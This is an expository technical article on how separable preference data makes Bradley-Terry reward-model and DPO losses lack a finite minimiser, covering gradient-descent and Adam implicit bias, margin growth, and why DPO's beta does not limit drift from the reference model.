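# What separable preference data does to Bradley-Terry reward models and direct preference optimization

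## Preference pairs, the logistic loss and separable data

Developers commonly adjust a language model to human preferences in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second network, the reward model, to score responses in line with those judgments, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method, DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgments. Both methods minimise the logistic loss on the same kind of data.

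Preference data is separable when a model can rank every training pair correctly. Statisticians have long known that on separable data, no finite parameters minimize the logistic loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters for as long as it runs. Preference data for language models tends to be separable, mostly because of how people collect it and how large the models are.

### The Bradley-Terry model

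A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the usual pipeline the language model produces two responses to x, and a human labeller picks the better one.

To turn such choices into numbers, both methods rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Every response has a scalar reward r(x, y), and response y beats response y' with probability

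P(y beats y') = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y'))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average, over all pairs, of

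−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Here m is the reward margin. As the margin grows, the loss on one pair falls from 0.693 at a margin of 0 to 0.127 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but it never reaches zero.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, up to a constant and a scale factor, this loss equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the preference rate in the data and the probability under the model, averaged over the compared pairs. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, so fitting pulls each modelled probability towards the corresponding rate. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best gap for an unrestricted predictor as the log-odds of the rate p, log(p/(1 − p)), which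 is 1.39 when p is 0.8 and infinite when p is 1.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same loss by a change of variables, in four steps.

The starting point is the objective of RLHF. It treats the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that drift.

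The next step solves this problem exactly. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average, under π, of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)].

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, since its values over all responses do not sum to 1. Dividing it by their sum, the partition function Z(x), makes it one. The objective then becomes the KL divergence of π from this new distribution, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

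π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. The third step leaves it in place for the moment and solves for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Finally, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_r gives the DPO loss on one pair:

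−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, Δ is the log-ratio margin, and the reward margin equals βΔ. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. The code requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models. Training normally starts from the reference model, so initially Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693 on every pair.

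The change of variables loses little generality, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward of this form can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But DPO counts a pair as correctly ranked when Δ is positive, which, as Wills and colleagues point out, means only that the policy has raised the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's above its value in the reference model. The policy may still give y_l the higher probability, and both responses may have become less likely than before.

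### Separability with a free score for each response

Classical statistics treats the simplest case, in which each item has its own score and the scores share no parameters. Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 found the condition for a finite maximum-likelihood estimate, which Bong and Rinaldo (2021) restate in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. A finite estimate, unique up to a constant added to all scores, exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, a path of arrows must lead from every item to every other.

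To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that group A won all its comparisons with group B. Adding a positive constant to every score in A leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and widens every gap between the groups in A's favor, so the loss falls. This works from any starting point, so no finite set of scores is best. In the simplest case, A is a single item that has never lost, and its best score is infinite.

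Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, carry over three terms from work on logistic regression. Under *complete separation*, some assignment of scores puts every winner strictly above the loser. Under *quasi-complete separation*, the best available assignment puts no winner below the loser but has to leave some of them level. Under *overlap*, the only assignment that puts no winner below the loser gives all items the same score. Three items A, B and C are enough to show each case:

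| Results | Case | Maximum-likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, A beats C, B beats C | Complete separation | All gaps infinite, all fitted probabilities 1 |
| The same, plus B beats A | Quasi-complete separation | A and B level, both infinitely far above C |
| The same, plus B beats A and C beats A | Overlap | B at 0.53, A at 0, C at −0.53 |

The loss has a finite minimiser, meaning a set of finite scores at which it reaches its lowest value, only when the data overlap. From here on, "separable" means complete separation, though quasi-complete separation also rules out a finite minimiser.

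A different problem arises when no item in one group is ever compared with an item in another. The data then gives no information about the gap between the two groups' scores, and Bong and Rinaldo also count this as a case where the estimate does not exist. This does no harm for language models, because the data never compares responses to different prompts and neither does the loss. Whether a finite minimiser exists for a prompt depends on the results of the comparisons within that prompt.

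### Separability with shared features

A reward model does not hold a separate score for each response. It computes all its scores from one set of parameters, and the simplest version is linear: r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of features and w the vector of weights. The reward margin of a pair is then w·δ, with the difference vector δ = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l). The data is separable if some w satisfies

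w·(φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)) > 0 for every pair.

If such a w exists, multiplying it by c > 0 multiplies every margin by c. The loss approaches zero as c grows, but it is positive at every finite point, so it has no finite minimiser. The same formula covers the free-score case if each response has its own coordinate. Then δ has +1 in the winner's coordinate, −1 in the loser's and 0 elsewhere, which is how Bong and Rinaldo write the likelihood.

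The scaling argument also covers full-size reward models, because developers usually build them by putting a linear layer on top of a transformer. Once such a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, enlarging the weights of that last layer lowers the loss further. DPO has no single layer that scales all the log-ratios at once. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) instead approximate the reward margin as a linear function of the change in the parameters. The difference vector becomes β times the difference between the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x), both taken at the starting point, and the DPO loss becomes ordinary logistic regression on these vectors. They assume separability. The approximation is good only while the parameters stay near their starting values, which limits its use in an argument about parameters that grow without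 bound.

### Why preference data for language models tends to be separable

Most pairs have only one label. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses of which people prefer the first 80% of the time. The correct reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If one person labels the pair once and sides with the majority, the preference rate in the data is 1 and the fitted gap is infinite. With probability 0.2, the person sides with the minority instead, and the fitted gap is infinite in the wrong direction. Too large a gap increases the expected loss on new labels. For this pair, the expected loss is 0.50 at the correct gap and 2.0 at a gap of 10.

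A few more labels per pair reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Five independent labellers agree unanimously on this pair about a third of the time, and ten do so about once in nine tries. If the five split four to one, the fitted gap is log 4, which is the true value. Statisticians who rank sports teams or products usually have repeated comparisons. For that setting, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition for a finite estimate: the comparisons connect all the items, and every compared pair has wins on both sides. The probability of meeting this condition is zero with one comparison per pair and approaches 1 as the number of comparisons per pair grows.

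Having a single label per pair would matter less if each response were also compared with many others. In most language-model datasets each response appears in only one pair, so the graph of winners and losers consists of isolated arrows, each of them completely separated. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse DPO assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has one free parameter. They prove that at every global minimum of the loss the log-ratio margin of each training pair is infinite, whatever the value of β. They acknowledge that the setting is simplistic but argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because real datasets have one or at most a few labels per pair and real policies have billions of parameters.

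If the n difference vectors are linearly independent, the data are separable even if the labels are pure noise. Let D be the matrix whose rows are these vectors. The equation Dw = b has a solution for every b, including the vector of all ones, and that solution gives every pair a margin of exactly 1. Reversing a label only flips the sign of a row, so the rows remain independent. Independence requires at least n parameters, a requirement language models easily meet. In one of their experiments, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on 1,000 pairs.

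What if there are more pairs than dimensions? This can happen when a developer freezes the transformer and trains only the linear layer on top, which may have a few thousand weights. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that a family of decision surfaces with d degrees of freedom has a natural capacity of 2d patterns. The result rests on a count. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Of the 2^n ways to put a plus or a minus on each point, a plane through the origin separates

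C(n, d) = 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where the terms in the brackets are binomial coefficients. Four points in the plane, for instance, have 16 labellings, of which a line through the origin separates 2·(1 + 3) = 8. In general the fraction is 1 up to n = d and exactly one half at n = 2d. Planes through the origin are the right ones to count here, since a reward gap has no constant term.

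In high dimensions, the change from separable to non-separable data is abrupt as the number of pairs grows. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a note on the result, approximates the separable fraction for large samples as ½[1 + erf(d√(2/n) − √(n/2))], where erf is the error function. For d = 4,096, coin-flip labels on 7,800 pairs are separable with probability above 99.999%, and on 8,600 pairs with probability below 0.001%. These figures do not carry over directly to real data. Labels that follow the features are easier to separate than coin flips, which raises the number of pairs that can be separated, while features concentrated in fewer than d dimensions lower it. Still, a frozen network with a small trainable layer can be unable to separate its data. A fully trainable network with far more parameters than pairs usually can, though whether actual training runs do so is an empirical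 question.

### Contradictions and cycles

Two patterns in the labels make the data inseparable, however large the model is. One occurs when two people give the same pair opposite labels. The pair's difference vector then appears once as δ and once as −δ, and no w has a positive inner product with both. Two similar but distinct pairs can have opposite labels and still be separable, because their difference vectors are linearly independent and a large network can fit both by memorising what distinguishes them.

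The other pattern is a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero whatever the rewards are, so they cannot all be positive. The best fit sets all three to zero, with a loss of 0.693 for each comparison. Wills and colleagues use the sum around such triangles to measure how far a set of preferences departs from the Bradley-Terry model, and show that extra capacity does not remove this part of the error. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, compared with one another, so a dataset with one pair per prompt contains no cycles.

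A few contradictory labels do not restore a finite minimiser. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs have two opposite labels each, and that the 10,000 difference vectors are linearly independent. The model can then set each margin independently. The best margin is 0 for the 100 disputed pairs, but for the other 9,900 the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. The data has gone from complete to quasi-complete separation. If each response has its own free score, a finite minimiser exists only if every comparison in the dataset lies on a cycle, where a pair with opposite labels counts as a cycle of length two.

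## Gradient descent when the logistic loss has no minimum

On separable data, gradient descent never stops changing the weights, but they follow a predictable path. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that the weights of a linear model grow logarithmically, in a direction that depends only on the data. Their theorem applies directly to a reward model if its developers train only the last layer, and later work extends parts of it to deeper networks and other optimisers. For DPO, the margin βΔ takes the place of the reward margin.

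Write δ_n for the difference vector of pair n, so that its reward margin is w·δ_n. The training loss is

L(w) = Σ_n log(1 + e^(−w·δ_n)).

Gradient descent starts at some w(0) and repeats the update w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)) with a fixed step size η. Summing the loss over pairs instead of averaging it only rescales η.

### Why the weights cannot settle

Let p_n = σ(w·δ_n) be the probability that the model gives to the label of pair n. Differentiating the loss gives

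−∇L(w) = Σ_n (1 − p_n) δ_n.

Each pair adds its difference vector to the update of w, weighted by the probability that the model still gives to the opposite label.

Now let w* be any weight vector that ranks every pair correctly. Taking the inner product of both sides with w* gives

−w*·∇L(w) = Σ_n (1 − p_n)(w*·δ_n).

At any finite w, every factor 1 − p_n is positive, and every w*·δ_n is positive by the choice of w*. The sum is therefore positive, so the gradient is nonzero and no finite w is a critical point.

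By a standard result, gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero if the step size η is small enough. For the logistic loss, η < 8/s² is small enough, where s is the largest singular value of the matrix of difference vectors. The gradient can approach zero only if every 1 − p_n does, so every margin must grow to infinity, which requires the norm of w to grow to infinity too.

### The direction and the speed

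Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1:

ŵ = argmin ‖w‖² subject to w·δ_n ≥ 1 for every n.

The vector ŵ is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method for separating two classes. Its direction, ŵ/‖ŵ‖, is called the max-margin direction because its smallest margin over the pairs, γ = 1/‖ŵ‖, is the largest that any vector of length 1 can achieve. The support pairs are those with ŵ·δ_n = 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest, so the direction of w(t) converges to the max-margin direction.

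The theorem assumes separable data, a linear model and a small constant step size. It holds for any starting point and for any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail. The loss has no term that rewards a large margin relative to the norm, so researchers call gradient descent's tendency to produce one the implicit bias of the optimiser.

To see where the max-margin direction comes from, suppose training has run long enough that all margins are large and w has nearly settled into a direction u, so that w ≈ su with s growing. The force of pair n is then close to e^(−s(u·δ_n)). For a pair with u·δ = 1 and a pair with u·δ = 2, the forces at s = 5 are 0.0067 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 150. At s = 10 the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margin.

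From then on, each update is a sum of the support pairs' difference vectors with non-negative coefficients. Because w grows without bound, these updates come to outweigh the starting point and everything that happened early in training. The limit therefore has the form

ŵ = Σ_n α_n δ_n, with α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 whenever ŵ·δ_n > 1.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the hard-margin problem, which is convex, so only its solution satisfies them. The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If ŵ·δ_n = 1 for the support pairs, their contribution to the gradient at scale s is proportional to e^(−s). Up to a constant, s then obeys ds/dt = e^(−s), whose solution is s = log t.

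The support pairs are the ones that the model ranks correctly by the smallest margin. Deleting any other pair leaves the limiting direction unchanged. In preference data, the support pairs are likely to include mislabelled pairs, because the model has to rank those against the pattern in the rest of the data.

### Rates of convergence

| Quantity | Rate for almost all datasets |
|---|---|
| Training loss | falls as 1/t |
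| Norm of w | grows as log t |
| Distance between w/‖w‖ and the max-margin direction | falls as 1/log t |
| Shortfall of the smallest margin, divided by ‖w‖, from γ | falls as 1/log t |

After t steps, the reward margin of a support pair is about log t plus a constant. Taking ten times as many steps adds 2.3 to the margin, and going from a thousand steps to a million adds 6.9. A pair with ŵ·δ_n = 3 gains three times as much. Halving the error in the direction requires roughly squaring the number of steps, so the training loss can be tiny long before the direction is accurate.

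Rough alignment comes much sooner. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. In Bao's simulations, w turns most of the way towards the max-margin direction early on, and its norm keeps growing long afterwards. Bao proves a weaker result, alignment up to a cosine of about √γ, which is only 0.32 when γ is 0.1. Bao also bounds the norm throughout training. If the difference vectors have length at most 1, the steps are infinitesimal and the average loss starts at L(0), then the norm at time t is at least log(1/L(0) + γ²t).

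Larger steps do not prevent the divergence. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends both the 1/t rate and the max-margin limit to any constant step size η, under some additional conditions on the data. With large steps, the loss may oscillate before it falls steadily. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) shows that in the worst case the oscillation time grows as a power of log η. For n pairs in d dimensions, the exponent is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2.

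### Rising held-out loss with better accuracy

How a linear model ranks a pair depends only on the direction of w, but the probability it gives to that ranking also depends on the norm of w. As training continues, the direction may improve while the growing norm makes every prediction more extreme, including the wrong ones.

If the max-margin direction misranks a held-out pair, with ŵ·δ = −1, the pair's margin after t steps is about −log t. Its loss is then about log t, which is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The loss on correctly ranked pairs falls towards zero, but this cannot offset the growth. Soudry and colleagues prove that one such misranked pair in the held-out set is enough to make the total held-out loss grow at least as fast as log t.

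They illustrate the effect with a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled images:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
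| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls by over a quarter. But most of the fall in error comes early. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the error falls by only 0.2 percentage points while the loss rises by half. The network is also not linear, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

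Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. That advice suits a classifier whose users need only the predicted label, but it suits a reward model less well because RLHF uses the size of the reward gaps as well as their sign. The growing weight norm makes the reward model overconfident, meaning that its predicted preference probabilities are more extreme than the rates at which people actually agree.

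### Partly separable data

Real preference data may contain contradictory labels, which rule out complete separation. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes how gradient descent behaves on any dataset, for a linear model that starts from zero, with step sizes and difference vector lengths of at most 1.

The preference pairs fall into two groups. A pair belongs to the separable group if some weight vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other pair a negative one. The difference vectors of the remaining pairs span a subspace S. Within S, the loss on those remaining pairs has a unique finite minimiser v̄, and the component of w(t) in S converges to it. The component orthogonal to S grows as log t, and its direction approaches the max-margin direction for the separable group's difference vectors after their components in S are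 removed.

In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the 100 disputed pairs span S, and only the other 9,900 margins diverge. Repeated labels thus keep margins finite only for pairs on which people disagree.

The finite part also converges faster than the direction. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared distance to v̄ by a multiple of (log t)²/√t, while their bound on the squared error in the direction shrinks only as log log t/log t.

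### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove an analogous result for networks that are homogeneous of degree L, meaning that multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

Lyu and Li assume that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin (the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is all the parameters) never decreases. The loss goes to zero and the norm goes to infinity. The norm grows as (log t)^(1/L), more slowly than in the linear case, but the output scales as the L-th power of the norm, so the smallest margin still grows as log t at any depth.

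The result about the direction is weaker for deep networks than for linear models. Any limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem, but that problem is not convex for a deep network, so gradient descent can end up at a point whose margin is not the largest possible. The proof covers ReLU networks only when the steps are infinitesimal, because for ordinary gradient descent it requires a smooth network.

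Bias terms break homogeneity. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the normalised margin nevertheless kept rising with or without them. At a constant learning rate, the margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the training loss dropped below 10^(−800).

A transformer fits the assumptions less well, because softmax attention and layer normalisation are not homogeneous in all the parameters. The theorem therefore does not establish a limiting direction for a full-size reward model. The scaling argument for the last layer still holds, and the linear theorem describes that layer if its input features stop changing.

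### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, separately for each parameter, and updates

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly the averages forget old gradients.

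Adam's division of m by √v can make the margins grow faster. Under gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradient, so the margins grow only logarithmically. In Adam, m and √v shrink together, so the steps can stay close to η while the gradient vanishes. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for a linear model, the training loss eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the step sizes. With step sizes of 1/√t, for instance, the smallest margin grows at least in proportion to √t.

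Adam also changes the limiting direction of the weights. When m/√v is close to ±1, every weight moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Zhang and colleagues show that Adam then maximises the smallest margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any weight) rather than the Euclidean norm. This is consistent with *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which found that the norm that defines the steepest step determines the limiting direction on separable data. For AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, the same paper found that the direction depends on the starting point and the step size.

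The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, that ε is zero, that β₁ is at most β₂, that no coordinate of the initial gradient is zero, and that the learning rate decays to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. Several of these assumptions turn out to matter:

- **Batches.** *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction instead.
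- **The constant ε.** Once the gradients are small compared with ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that for small ε a linear model first comes close to the largest ℓ∞ margin and approaches the largest Euclidean margin only much later. The switch comes when the average of 1 − p_n is of the order of ε. At the common default of 10^(−8), the smallest of n reward margins is then roughly between 18.4 − log n and 18.4. Growth becomes logarithmic after that, but by then the model is already almost certain of every label.
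- **The learning-rate schedule.** Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study homogeneous networks of degree L with a learning rate proportional to t^a, again with ε = 0 and the whole dataset in each step.

The schedule matters because v cannot shrink by more than a factor of β₂ per step. If the squared gradient falls faster than that, early gradients dominate v for the rest of training. Adam then turns into gradient descent with momentum and with relative step sizes that differ between parameters and depend on how the run began. Gronich and Vardi find three cases:

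| Exponent a | Margin that Adam maximises |
|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | ℓ∞ margin |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries |
| Above 1/L − 1/2 | A weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on the run |

The last case includes a constant learning rate for any network with L above 2. For deep linear networks in that case, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm describes Adam's limit for every dataset and starting point. Their results hold in the KKT sense for a continuous-time version of Adam, provided the loss goes to zero and the normalised margin stays above some positive value.

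They also derive how fast the loss falls. When a is above 1/L − 1, the negative logarithm of the loss grows by about −½ log β₂ per step, and the learning rate does not affect this leading term. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, the smallest margin rises by about 1 every 2,000 steps late in training. A three-layer network trained on 1,024 MNIST images matched the predicted rate for schedules with a of −0.5 and above. The margins with ε = 0 and ε = 10^(−8) differed little for most of training. The optimiser therefore affects which direction the parameters take and can make the margins grow far faster than log t, but the loss still has no minimum.

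### AdamW

AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. If Adam's own step moves a weight by at most about η, decay cancels that step when the weight reaches 1/λ in absolute value, so the weight cannot grow further. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that AdamW can converge only to KKT points of the problem of minimising the loss under a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang and colleagues note that this result assumes AdamW converges and leaves out ε.

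Such a limit keeps the margins finite, but it is loose in practice. With λ = 0.01, each weight may reach 100, far larger than typical weights in a language model. Decay is also slow at the small learning rates common in fine-tuning. With η = 10^(−6) and the same λ, it shrinks a weight by one part in a hundred million per step.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a reward model has two features, a score for accuracy and a score for clarity, and three training pairs. In pair 1 the preferred response is 1 point ahead on accuracy, in pair 2 it is half a point ahead on clarity, and in pair 3 it is 3 points ahead on accuracy. The other differences are zero, so

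δ₁ = (1, 0), δ₂ = (0, ½), δ₃ = (3, 0).

The hard-margin problem requires w₁ ≥ 1, ½w₂ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is ŵ = (1, 2), which gives the pairs margins of 1, 1 and 3. Pairs 1 and 2 are the support pairs, and ŵ = 1·δ₁ + 4·δ₂. Clarity gets twice the weight of accuracy because the responses in pair 2 differ only in clarity, and only by half a point.

Training starts at w = (0, 0), where all three pairs pull with force ½. The first step therefore points along δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = (4, ½), only 7° from the accuracy axis, while ŵ lies at 63.4°. For very small steps the equations can be solved exactly. With t as the step size times the number of steps, the path is:

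| t | Weights | Angle | Norm | Margins of pairs 1, 2 and 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.91, 0.24) | 15.0° | 0.94 | 0.91, 0.12, 2.72 | 1.04 |
| 10 | (2.41, 1.88) | 38.0° | 3.06 | 2.41, 0.94, 7.23 | 0.42 |
| 100 | (4.60, 6.26) | 53.7° | 7.77 | 4.60, 3.13, 13.8 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | (6.90, 11.01) | 57.9° | 12.99 | 6.90, 5.50, 20.7 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 24.86) | 60.9° | 28.44 | 13.8, 12.4, 41.4 | 0.000005 |

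Pair 3 dominates the first steps, but its force then becomes negligible. At t = 100 its force is 0.000001, against 0.010 for pair 1 and 0.042 for pair 2. Without pair 3, the accuracy weight at t = 1,000 would be only 0.003 lower. From t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand and the norm more than doubles, but the angle changes by only 3° and is still 2.5° short of its limit.

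Two held-out pairs show how ranking accuracy can improve while average loss rises. In the first, the preferred response is one point clearer but one point less accurate, so the difference vector is (−1, 1). In the second, the preferred response is equally accurate but half a point less clear, so the vector is (0, −½). At t = 10, the model misranks both pairs and the average loss is 1.13. By t = 1,000, it ranks only the first correctly, and the average loss has risen to 2.76.

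## Why DPO's β does not keep the policy near the reference model

The RLHF objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so adding 1 nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e.) The DPO loss contains the same β, and many descriptions give it the same meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that it controls the strength of the KL penalty. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences.

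The DPO loss has no KL term. The loss multiplies the log-ratio margin Δ by β, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as converting log-ratio margins into preference logits, the reward margins of the Bradley-Terry model. The KL penalty enters only through the derivation, which assumes that the policy is already optimal for its implicit reward. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) therefore concludes that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. On separable data, no finite parameters are optimal, so training never reaches such a solution.

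### An infinite reward gap overrides any β

For the optimal policy under the RLHF objective, the reward gap equals βΔ, the marginal cost of moving probability from y_l to y_w. Hence

Δ = (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

If people prefer y_w at a rate p, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives:

| Preference rate p | Reward gap | Optimal Δ at β = 0.1 | Optimal Δ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
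| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 92.1 | 9.21 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In every row but the last, a tenfold increase in β reduces the margin tenfold. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their argument on the last row, where p is 1 and the optimal policy gives y_l a probability of zero whatever β is. They conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. Preference data typically has only one label per pair, which makes this worse because every observed preference rate is then 0 or 1.

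Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy as an objective that maximises the average log-odds of being preferred, minus β times the KL divergence. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Replacing the log-odds with a bounded function of the preference rate keeps the KL penalty effective even at a rate of 1. Their alternative loss, IPO, is based on this idea.

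Those who treat β as a limit on drift are right when the rewards are bounded. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) includes a short proof. Let every reward lie between −R and R. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model does, and the reference model pays no KL penalty. The penalty on the optimal policy therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains, which is at most 2R:

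β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R.

With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the drift is at most 100 nats, and doubling β halves this limit. But the limit assumes that the implicit rewards are bounded by R. On separable data, the DPO loss does not bound them, so the bound has to come from something other than β.

### DPO as logistic regression on gradients

Training stops long before any margin is infinite, so the path matters as well as the limit. For many pairs at once, the path is easiest to describe with the linear approximation of Sasaki and Sato, which turns the DPO loss into logistic regression with difference vectors βg_i. Here g_i is the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients for pair i at the starting parameters θ₀. If d is the change from θ₀, then

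βΔ_i ≈ βg_i·d.

Starting from d = 0 and taking infinitesimal steps, gradient descent on the summed loss gives

d(T) = Σ_i A_i(T) βg_i, with A_i(T) = ∫₀ᵀ σ(−βΔ_i) dt.

The weight A_i is the total force from pair i over training. If the vectors βg_i are separable, then by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the direction of d converges to the max-margin direction.

With β included, the constraints of the hard-margin problem become βg_i·d ≥ 1. If d₁ is the solution at β = 1, the solution at any other β is d₁/β, so every β gives the same max-margin direction and support pairs. To leading order, the parameters move by d₁(log t)/β, so the reward margin of a support pair grows like log t at any β, while its Δ grows like (log t)/β. A larger β slows the late drift by a constant factor but does not stop it.

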